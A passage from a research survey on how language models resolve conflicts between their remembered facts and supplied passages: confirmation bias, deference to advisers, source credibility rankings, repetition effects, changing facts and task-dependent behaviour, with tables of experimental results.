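A program made the experiment's false claims by picking a random name of the right type. A random name is probably less believable as the director of a blockbuster than as the director of an obscure film, so part of the slope could come from less believable claims rather than stronger memories. Jeripity Venkata identifies the plausibility of the substitute names as a confound in tests of this kind.

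### When the memory is wrong

Keeping its own answer when passages contradict it helps a model only if that answer is right, and most of the early experiments did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Jin and colleagues separated them by asking eight models questions with no documents and sorting the answers. They then showed the models three passages supporting a false answer after each right answer, and three supporting the true answer after each wrong one. The table shows how often five of the models kept their original answers, as measured by the memorization ratio.

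| Model | Natural Questions, memory right | Natural Questions, memory wrong | TriviaQA, memory right | TriviaQA, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.1% | 50.7% | 19.6% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 8.5% | 17.5% | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 13.1% | 12.9% | 19.1% | 17.4% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 9.8% | 2.8% | 17.9% | 8.5% |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 7.2% | 1.3% | 16.1% | 8.8% |

ChatGPT kept its wrong answers more than twice as often as its right ones. The two FLAN-T5 models, which are smaller and have much less factual knowledge, kept their right answers more often than their wrong ones. Jin and colleagues compare ChatGPT's behaviour to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in a field overestimate their ability. They also found that models were highly confident in the wrong answers they kept.

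The comparison with people is awkward because the effect appeared in the most capable models. Jin and colleagues presumably mean that even a capable model has weak areas that it fails to detect. But the claim about capable models is based mostly on ChatGPT's results. LLaMA2 13B showed the same effect, clearly on Natural Questions and slightly on TriviaQA, while most of the other models showed little difference or the opposite effect.

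The two halves of the experiment also used different evidence. ChatGPT wrote the false passages, while the true ones appear to have been ordinary Wikipedia text. A passage written to prove a point tends to state its answer plainly, but an encyclopedia article may mention it only in passing. ChatGPT may have abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones because the false passages were clearer. This cannot be the whole explanation unless ChatGPT was unusually receptive to text it had written, since the FLAN-T5 models were given the same two kinds of text and abandoned wrong answers more readily.

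Scoring may also have produced part of the gap. ChatGPT tends to answer in full sentences. With no documents, its replies to Natural Questions matched the expected answer exactly only 25.8% of the time, but on average they contained 59.8% of the expected answer's words. That 34-point difference was the largest of any model, compared with 15 for LLaMA2 13B and 9 for each FLAN-T5 model. If the researchers sorted answers by exact match, many of the ChatGPT memories they counted as wrong were right answers in long sentences. The true passages would have agreed with those memories, and ChatGPT would have been correct to keep them.

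In a second experiment from the same paper, by contrast, all eight models kept their own right answers more often than their wrong ones when the prompt contained equal numbers of true and misleading passages, along with irrelevant ones. ChatGPT's ratios were 69.2% for right answers and 51.8% for wrong ones. This comparison was also uneven, because the true passages supported every right answer, while a wrong one had support only if a misleading passage happened to repeat it. The result therefore doesn't refute the first one, but it shows how much the models' apparent tendency to keep their errors depends on what else is in the prompt.

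Naphade also claims that larger models are more resistant to evidence. In the main comparison, the average shift in probability was 0.74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-70B and 7.5 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, about ten times as much. These averages are supposed to count movement in either direction, but they nearly equal the change in each model's average probability of "yes" (from 68.1% to 68.8% and from 55.1% to 62.9%), in which movements towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. The larger model changed its answer on 12.1% of questions and the smaller one on 17.1%, a much smaller gap. Across ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did tend to shift less, but size explained less than half of the variation.

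Memory can also help a model choose between passages. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested models on competing evidence in two languages, using PopQA and StrategyQA. Accuracy was highest when the model remembered the right answer in both languages and lowest when it remembered a wrong answer in both. The language of the question also influenced which memory guided the choice, so a model can favour different evidence when the question is asked in the other language. That is hard to justify on the basis of the evidence itself.

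### Challenging the model's earlier reply

In a conversation, the model may have answered the question before contrary evidence appears. Unlike a supporting document, that answer adds no evidence to the information the model already had.

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the contrary sentence 99.1% of the time when it appeared alone and 85.1% of the time when it came after the model's own answer. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. The prompt with the model's own answer also included a statement that a new source disagreed. That wording may have made the models less likely to follow the contrary sentence, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the models seeing their own answers.

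*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a model seeing its own earlier answer. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second message then gave another language model's choice and the percentage of the time that this adviser was right. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or say nothing. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

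Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first reply and in 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the reply also made Gemma more confident. With no advice, and therefore no new information, its confidence was about 21 percentage points higher than an ideal reasoner's.

The researchers then tested other explanations. Gemma might have been copying its earlier answer without rereading the question, so they gave it a trivial task (which of two numbers is even) and replaced its reply with the wrong answer. It corrected the answer in 74.5% of trials, so it was still reading the question. It also wasn't just relying on the prompt over its memory, because the effect persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. But the effect disappeared when the researchers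 attributed the visible answer to another language model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

This shows bias much more clearly than any of the document experiments do. The same words had a different effect depending on who supposedly wrote them, even though the author's identity had no bearing on a city's latitude. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also kept answers that were visible to them.

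Yet Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their models did not show confirmation bias. They knew Gemma's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy, so they could calculate how far each piece of advice should have moved that confidence. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it gave too much weight to advice that contradicted that answer. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement, and only 1.10 times as far after agreement.

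The points at which Gemma switched answers show how large its error was. If an adviser is right 70% of the time, disagreement multiplies the odds of the original answer by 30/70, so an ideal reasoner should switch only if its initial confidence was below 70%. The same reasoning applies at other accuracies.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
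|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the adviser was right half the time on a two-way question. That is no better than chance, but Gemma usually deferred to the adviser unless Gemma was at least 77% confident in its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made models too deferential. The advice in their study was only a letter and a percentage, so models may respond differently to documents that give reasons.

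*DERELAB* (2026) found the opposite error in a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions. Models had to revise a conclusion when new evidence weakened it. They showed a statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5-mini correctly identified that the evidence weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but often failed to apply this to the main question, which it answered correctly only 20.3% of the time. The bias almost disappeared when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering.

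Naphade, by contrast, found that step-by-step reasoning changed the models' average probability by less than half a percentage point, possibly because the experiment asked for the reasoning after the model had answered. If seeing its own answer makes a model more confident, it may then use the reasoning mainly to defend that answer.

### Several things called confirmation bias

Psychologists use "confirmation bias" for several habits. *CogBias* (2026) lists three: testing only cases where one's hypothesis predicts success, reading ambiguous evidence as favourable, and remembering selectively. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the model cannot look for evidence and the passages are not ambiguous, so none fits very well.

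Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested the first habit directly. They told eleven models that a sequence of three numbers followed a hidden rule, and let them propose further sequences to find it. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess instead of ones that could have proved it wrong. Instructions to consider alternatives, borrowed from work on human reasoning, raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. The term "confirmation bias" is fair here, because the models were responsible for choosing the evidence and chose poorly. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the term in a third sense, to mean amplifying whatever the user's question presupposes, which might involve abandoning the model's own answer. A model could easily have one of these faults without the others.

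On matters of opinion, a model may not be wrong either to keep its view or to change it. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine leading models human-written arguments on 107 disputed issues, from school uniforms to drone warfare. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments. The arguments shifted the models' positions significantly on many issues, but on some, even one-sided arguments had no effect. Triedman and Shmatikov take no position on whether models should be more or less open-minded, but they point out that an open-minded model is also easier to manipulate.

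A fair test on factual questions must separate the model's confidence from its accuracy. A model cannot detect which of its confident answers are false, so it will inevitably defend some errors as firmly as correct answers. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) selects questions on which the model is confident but wrong, exposes it to contrary evidence during search or tool use, and compares the results with a control set on which the model is confidently right or has no confident answer. This comparison distinguishes a general reluctance to change answers from a failure to recognise good evidence.

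*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes that a question-answering system attach a learned confidence to each fact the model states, express its trust in the documents as an explicit number, and keep both sources in the answer. An operator could then see why the system kept a remembered answer and challenge the confidence behind it, whereas the memorization ratio shows only that the system kept the answer.

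## Official sources against repeated claims

Most of the experiments so far did not vary who had supplied the evidence. The source matters because a civil registry usually has better information about someone's date of birth than a stranger on social media does. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models take the source into account, and whether repeating a claim from a less official source can lead models to favor it.

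### Invented people and invented sources

The researchers avoided naming real people in the passages because the model might have answered from memory, and they wanted to study only the conflict between passages. They also avoided naming real newspapers because the model might have responded to a particular paper's politics or reputation, which would have been weak evidence of how it treats newspapers in general.

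Schuster and colleagues used 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset, each described by a table of facts. They changed one value in each table to an equally plausible alternative. In one example, two tables describe Sarah Kim, a small business owner of "Evendese" nationality. The tables agree on her height, eye colour and politics, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time, so neither version had much of an advantage to begin with.

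The sources, also fictional, included government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", local newspapers, private people with common American names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. None of them has a track record, so if a model favors the registry, it can only be because the name sounds official.

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. These date from 2024 and 2025 and have 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read two conflicting tables and a question, then had to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability of each letter, first without sources and then with them:

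source preference = p(answer | both tables, sources named) − p(answer | both tables, no sources)

If naming the sources raises the probability of the registry's answer from 0.55 to 0.75, the score is +0.20. The subtraction removes any bias the model has toward the value itself. As with the persuasion score, a positive score does not mean the model changed its answer.

Many of the models had a strong bias towards either the first or the second table shown. Schuster and colleagues averaged the results over both orders, but this bias could still hide a source preference, because the source can have little effect on a model that almost always chooses the second table. Models with stronger position bias did tend to show weaker source preferences.

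### Registries, newspapers and strangers

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking was government first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Rewording the instructions, changing the answer letters to numbers or making the sources less prominent did not change the overall order.

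The differences between sources can be small even when their ranking is consistent. Gemma-3-4B's preference for a government source was 29.6 points over no source but only 3.4 points over a social media user.

All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. To check that the models weren't just favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

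Personal traits had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles, as well as newspapers from the same place as the person or thing in question. Some research has found that people consider men more credible, so the models did not simply reproduce that bias.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing any tables. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one the model had acted on, but significantly stronger. In 38 combinations, the two preferences were opposite. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, gave more weight to young people than old people when it resolved conflicts, but named the older person as more credible when asked. A developer who asks a model which sources it trusts may therefore get a misleading answer.

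Considering the source is sensible when nothing else separates two claims, but the type of source is a crude guide. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than *Pravda*, a Soviet newspaper. They do not propose that models should follow their ranking.

Answering that the tables don't settle the question would often be better than choosing a value. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, even when the two values were equally plausible and the tables had no sources. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability, 59.4%, but this fell to 45.8% when the tables had sources.

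### Real outlets and shops

Models respond to the reputations of real sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with the same content but different sources, and asked which was better. The larger models strongly preferred some sources and mostly agreed on which ones.

Some of these preferences were reasonable. The models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Other preferences made less sense. Models weighted a source differently depending on whether its age was given as "established in" a certain year or as the equivalent number of "years old". Some models favoured outlets with more followers and others those with fewer, whereas all the models Schuster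 and colleagues tested favoured outlets with more.

In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues gave the models three articles about each of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Most of the models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often when they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

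Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found similar preferences in newer models that ran their own web searches for products, hotels and research papers. The twelve models included GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash. The researchers paired search results so that one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and looked at cases where the model selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically selected the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it selected the worse item 2% of the time.

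The preferred sites' items might have been better in ways the list of requirements missed. To test this, Song and colleagues kept each item's text and changed only the site it appeared to come from. Every model selected the same items more often when they appeared to come from a preferred site, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points depending on the model and type of search.

Missing information explains part of this preference. When a user wanted a low price and neither product listing gave one, some models reasoned that the preferred shop was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced the preference by 28.3 points in Tulu-3-8B, but by only 2.8 in Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen still chose the familiar shop most of the time, even when both listings gave the price.

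Both studies show that a source's name can affect what a user sees, even when the content is the same, but neither tests which of two contradictory facts a model accepts.

### Two users against one registry

Earlier experiments found that models tend to follow the majority of passages, but a majority usually has both more sources and more text. Schuster and colleagues separated the two by comparing conflicting claims from social media users and a government agency, the least and most trusted types of source in their ranking. The baseline was one user's table against one government table. They then strengthened the users' side in three ways and measured how much the source-preference score changed.

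| Support for the social media answer | Users | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| One table credited to both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to favouring the social media answer over the government one when it appeared in two tables from two users. They still favoured the government answer when a single table named both users. They switched to the social media answer again when the same table appeared twice under one user's name, even though no second user had confirmed the claim.

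The first and third rows are the cleanest comparison because their prompts are almost identical apart from one username. Replacing the repeated user with a second person added only 3.9 points. When there were already two users, giving each of them a separate table added 27.7 points. Nearly all of the apparent majority effect therefore came from showing the table again rather than from having another person agree.

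The single table with two names is somewhat weaker evidence, because a model could overlook a second username in a heading. But such an oversight can't explain why one user with two tables did almost as well as two users.

An ideal reasoner would ignore an exact repeat of a claim by the same user. A second user making the same claim could justify some change, though perhaps not much if both users may have copied it from the same source. The models did nearly the opposite, shifting a lot in response to the repeat and only a little in response to the second user.

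Models preferred a table from a named source to one marked "No source available" when each appeared once, but in most cases they preferred the unsourced table when it appeared twice. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so naming a source did partly counteract it.

### What counts as a repeat

A second copy adds another table to the prompt as well as more words. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words supporting one side of a question, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting the text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points, depending on the model and dataset, even though it added no repetition. Some of the 30-point effect in Schuster and colleagues' test may therefore come from the extra table rather than the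 repeated words.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* found that the source plays a larger role. Its researchers showed models 80 false claims about invented people, along with news reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the reports. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Reports supporting the claim | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
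|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 0% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 3B usually accepted a claim repeated by three different outlets, but three copies from one outlet had no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Schuster and colleagues that the same model favoured a table repeated by a single user. The difference may be due to the task. Their models had to choose between two answers, so a slight preference for the repeated one could determine the choice, whereas here the model could reject the claim.

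Even so, Llama 3.2 3B did not distinguish independent reports from copies. It accepted the claims just as often when a note said that all three reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims with the same note, so it could use information about a shared origin when given it.

Schuster and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement to be more accurate because they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) suggests that this comparison fits some models better than others. In a simulated social network, repetition specifically raised Gemma-3-4B's ratings of how true claims were. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated posts higher on every quality, while GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth ratings and was mildly sceptical of repeats. Both the Gemma and the Qwen model had favoured repeated tables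 in Schuster and colleagues' test, so a model can evidently favour repeated text without specifically judging it more likely to be true.

### Repetition in long documents

The same bias appears when the conflicting claims are scattered through a long text. Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, inserted three contradictory statements into Wikipedia articles of about 5,000 words. For example, the statements might give Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith as the capital of the invented country Xaltruvia. The researchers varied each statement's position and repeated some statements two or five times.

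Repeating an answer made all eight open models more likely to choose it. When the statements appeared in a row at the start of an unrelated article, stating an answer five times multiplied Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing it by 63. For Llama-3.3-70B, five statements multiplied the odds by 2.3, and two statements by 3.6. Qwen2.5-32B also responded less to five statements than to two, so the effect in these two models did not simply grow with the number of statements.

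Position also mattered, but its effect depended on the model and the layout. When the three statements were together at the start of the article, Llama-3.1-8B favored the first over the last, and the last statement's odds of being chosen were about an eighth of the first's. When they were spaced out near the end, it favored the last over the first, and the last statement's odds were about 14 times the first's.

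The invented names themselves also affected the model's answers. In the baseline layout, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing Zequarith as the capital were about a twelfth of its odds of choosing Dralveth. This illustrates why Schuster and colleagues measured each answer's probability before adding the sources.

Kurfalı and Östling also let the models write their answers. Across ten models, 82.6% of the replies named one answer, 14.2% named more than one, and 3.1% declined to choose or expressed uncertainty. Kurfalı (2026) calls naming only one answer "conflict blindness". It differs from hallucination because part of the text supports the answer, but the model leaves out the part that contradicts it. The prompt ended with "Answer:", which may have encouraged short replies. But in a trial with 50 documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently identified the contradiction and usually declined to give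 a single answer, so the wording did not force models to choose one.

The written answer matched the most probable answer only 67.9% of the time on average. Schuster and colleagues' results are also based on probabilities, so they warrant some caution, though the problem is probably smaller there because their models only had to produce a letter.

### Reducing the effect

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition. When Schuster and colleagues did this, their models shifted back towards the government source, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. The instruction reduced the effect of repetition more than the effect of a real majority.

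The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B using distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce another's output (the teacher's). Both started as the same model, and the teacher stayed unchanged. The teacher saw each pair of tables once, while the student saw the same pair both with and without a repeated table. Training adjusted the student to reduce this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without the repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with the repeat)

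D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The larger term trains the student to answer as if it had not seen the repeat, and the smaller one limits changes to its other preferences. The researchers trained the student with newspapers and private people as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users to see whether the effect generalized.

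The training worked fairly well when combined with a prompt about credibility, though these results do not show what the training achieved alone. When an unsourced table conflicted with a government one, the effect of repeating the unsourced table fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the competing table came from a social media user, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1. That should leave the government source about two points ahead on average, even when the user's table appears twice.

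The remedy may also make a model give too little weight to independent agreement. After training, Gemma's responses differed less between cases where two users had separate tables and cases where two users were named on one table. This is an improvement if the users copied each other, but a mistake if they found the information independently. The training rewarded the model for ignoring repeats and does not seem to have included cases where a second source should have changed the answer.

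Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that their models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and that the evidence was in English and in neat tables with equally plausible values. Reasoning might help, as it did for Qwen3-32B's confirmation bias in *DERELAB*, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that in a setting this simple, an operator could just delete the duplicates.

Deleting duplicates is harder with real news, but it can help. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* inserted claims into a collection of 15,084 real articles and used software to group reports that appeared to be copies. When phi4 received one report from each group, the share of copied lies it accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of truths it accepted fell by only 2.4 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of truths accepted fell by 10 points.

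Software that compares wording detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. A second program, which checked whether an article named any new people, places or organisations, detected most of those rewrites but only 17% of the naturally occurring articles that drew on the same source.

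## Real documents, changed facts and different tasks

In most of the experiments so far, researchers made up the contradiction, and sometimes the people and places too. This gave them control over the evidence, but it often meant that the passage was false and the model's memory was right. Operators, by contrast, usually add documents to prompts because they expect the model's memory to be wrong or out of date. The right response also depends on the task. A program that summarises a contract should follow the contract, while one that checks claims may need to reject the text it is given.

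### Correcting a wrong memory with a real passage

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual test by finding questions that a model got wrong, then giving it a genuine passage containing the right answer. For example, a model that answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 was given a biographical passage saying he caught cholera.

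The researchers first asked each model the questions from six reading-comprehension datasets without the passages. They removed the questions it answered correctly, and also those where the passage did not contradict its wrong answer, such as when the answer was merely too broad. Then they asked the remaining questions again with the passages.

Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, had a conflict of this kind on 54% of the Natural Questions items. The larger Mixtral-8x7B had one on 39%, presumably because it had learned more facts. These figures reflect gaps in a model's knowledge of particular test questions, so they don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. The table gives the results for Llama2-7B.

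| Dataset | Questions with a conflict | Kept its wrong answer | Switched to the right answer | Gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54% | 1.4% | 79.6% | 19.0% |
| SQuAD | 67% | 0.4% | 90.3% | 9.3% |
| NewsQA | 82% | 0.8% | 72.0% | 27.1% |
| TriviaQA | 33% | 3.4% | 79.3% | 17.3% |
| SearchQA | 28% | 2.2% | 61.5% | 36.3% |
| HotpotQA | 69% | 1.3% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

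The model rarely kept its wrong answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did so in 3.5% of cases on average, though in 12.0% on TriviaQA. New wrong answers were much more common, but many weren't mistakes. When the researchers read 100 such replies from Mixtral-8x7B, 42 had the wrong format and another 23 were acceptable answers marked as wrong.

These rates are far below T5's in 2021, and Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring their documents is not a significant problem in practice. That may be right for systems with trusted documents, but more changed between the tests than the realism of the documents. For Natural Questions, the researchers prompted the models to extract the answer directly from the context, a wording they chose because it gave the highest accuracy. The model's remembered answer was also wrong in every case and the passage correct, so a model that always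 followed the passage would have scored perfectly.

The scoring method also affected the results. When the researchers dropped their filters and counted only exact matches as correct, Llama2-7B seemed to keep its wrong answer on 7.3% of the Natural Questions items and to switch to the right one on only 39.3%. Many of the answers from memory that were marked wrong were in fact right but worded differently. This makes it more likely that exact matching also exaggerated how often ChatGPT kept its wrong answers in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

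### When the old answer is also on the page

In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the passage. For example, one question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The model had answered Beyoncé from memory, and the passage named Coldplay as the headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the passages after which the model kept that answer, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% of all the passages. Its presence raised the chance that the model would keep it by 4 to 11 percentage points.

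Kortukov and colleagues call this a parametric bias: the model's memory interferes with its reading. A simpler explanation is that passages with two plausible candidates are harder to read, so the researchers tried masking the old answer. This cut the failures on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 0.7%, but the model did not get more questions right. It mostly gave a different wrong answer, which suggests that some of these passages were difficult for it.

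They then added the old answer to the end of the original passages, after the words "Unrelated text". A human reader would ignore this, but Llama2-7B kept its old answer on 12.5% of the Natural Questions items, up from 1.4%, and on 12.0% of the SQuAD items, up from 0.4%. The effect is large, but the baseline passages had no added text. A different wrong name in the same place might also have misled the model, and comparing the two would show how much its memory contributed. Fine-tuning on each dataset roughly halved the average effect, from 7.9 points to 4.3. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama2, the effect was 4.8 points.

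Real web pages create this situation fairly often because they include past facts. A page about a public office, for example, names earlier holders as well as the current one. On questions whose answers change over time, the studied models' answers from memory appeared on the correct source page 23% to 34% of the time, and about half of the answers that appeared were wrong. A page that should correct a model's outdated answer may therefore seem to support it.

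### Facts that change and facts that don't

Outdated memories differ from other errors because a model could in principle predict them. Baseball players change teams but not birthplaces, so if a passage disagrees with the model about a player's team, the player may have moved. If they disagree about his birthplace, either the passage or the memory was always wrong.

The odds calculation from the first section shows how much this should matter. Suppose a model was 95% sure of both facts when its training ended, and three in ten players have changed teams since. The odds for the birthplace are still 19:1, but the odds for the team are only about 2:1, because the probability that the model is still right about the team is 0.95 × 0.7, or roughly 67%. If a contrary passage divides either one's odds by 3, the birthplace still has a probability of 86%, while the old team falls to 40%. An ideal reasoner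 would accept the passage about the team and reject the one about the birthplace, even if the two passages were equally convincing.

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, tested whether models do this. They took 2,380 facts that had changed during 2025, and a similar number of stable ones, from Wikidata. Almost all the models they tested had been trained only on earlier data. For each fact, a language model wrote a true passage and a false one, each three or four sentences long. For the baseball player Juan Soto, the true passages gave his team as the New York Mets and his birthplace as Santo Domingo. The false ones gave the Chicago White Sox and Havana.

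This gives four combinations, two of which are useful here. The model should answer from memory when a stable fact comes with a false passage, and from the passage when a fact has changed and the passage is true. Whether a fact can change doesn't help the model detect a false report of a recent transfer, because players do move and the model has no way to check where. The table shows the results for six reasoning models.

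| Model | Stable fact, false passage: true answer | Stable fact, false passage: false answer | Changed fact, true passage: true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6% | 57.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 11.4% | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.1% | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.0% | 94.0% | 83.2% |

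All six models accepted most of the false passages about stable facts, partly because some models lacked the correct facts to begin with. Without a passage, Qwen-3-8B got only 42.8% of the stable facts right, and GPT-OSS-120B got 57.0%. But both did much worse with a false passage than with none, so the passages also changed correct answers to wrong ones.

OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models resisted false passages best but also had the lowest scores with true ones. That looks more like general caution than an ability to tell which facts change. With a true passage, GPT-OSS-20B rarely repeated its own earlier answer (10.1% of the time). It gave the new answer 51.5% of the time, so many of its other replies must have matched neither.

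Wallat and colleagues also had a language model search the reasoning traces for any sign that the tested models had settled the conflict by considering whether the fact could change. The standard prompt asked the models to evaluate the passage critically but didn't mention change. With this prompt, between 3% and 36% of the traces for changed facts contained such an argument, for example that a player might have moved. For stable facts, where the argument would be that something like a birthplace can't change, the share never exceeded 1.3%.

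An analysis of 2,000 traces from two of the models suggests where this fails. With stable facts and false passages, Qwen-3-8B identified a disagreement in only 16.8% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it could answer half of them correctly from memory. GPT-OSS-120B identified one in 42.3% of cases. It also discussed whether the fact could change in 79.0% of cases, but used that to accept or reject the passage in only 3.5%. It usually accepted the false passage. Had it rejected the passage, the missing argument would not be a failure, since a model that reliably recalls Santo Domingo can reject Havana without considering whether a birthplace can change.

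Asking the models to consider whether facts can change helped them with changed facts. With true passages, GPT-OSS-20B's score rose from 51.5% to 71.6% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 63.7% to 74.5%. A prompt that gave only today's date and the model's training cutoff produced more than half of these gains. Neither prompt made the models noticeably better at rejecting false passages about stable facts. The abstract of *When Facts Change* says that the prompting "does not improve factual accuracy", which understates the gains on changed facts.

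### One fact, five tasks

In these tests, the right choice depended on the fact, but it can also depend on what the user has asked for. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, held the facts constant and varied the task. They took their questions from two collections in which each question has more than one acceptable answer. They asked a model each question in several ways and treated the answer it consistently favoured as its memory.

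The model then received a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an absurd one. For example, one question is what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's answer is ejected boulders, a plausible alternative is Martian gravity, and an absurd one is an alien dance party. The plausible alternatives came from the original collections, while a language model wrote the absurd ones.

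| Task | What the model must do | Response that counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question | The passage's sentence |
| Reading | Answer from the passage alone | The passage's answer |
| Recall | Answer from memory and ignore the passage | The model's own answer |
| Combining | Use both memory and the passage | Both answers |
| Two passages | Answer from one passage on each side | Both answers |

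Conflict between the passage and a model's prior knowledge made little difference to copying. Some of the six models did slightly better with absurd passages, perhaps because the relevant sentence was easier to spot. On the reading task, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its prior knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its prior knowledge, despite instructions to use only the passage.

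GPT-5.2 also struggled with recall. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's memory, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and only 33.7% when the passage was plausible. So the same model sometimes drew on the wrong source, whether it was supposed to use the passage or its memory. Making the instructions stronger or weaker changed the models' scores but not this pattern.

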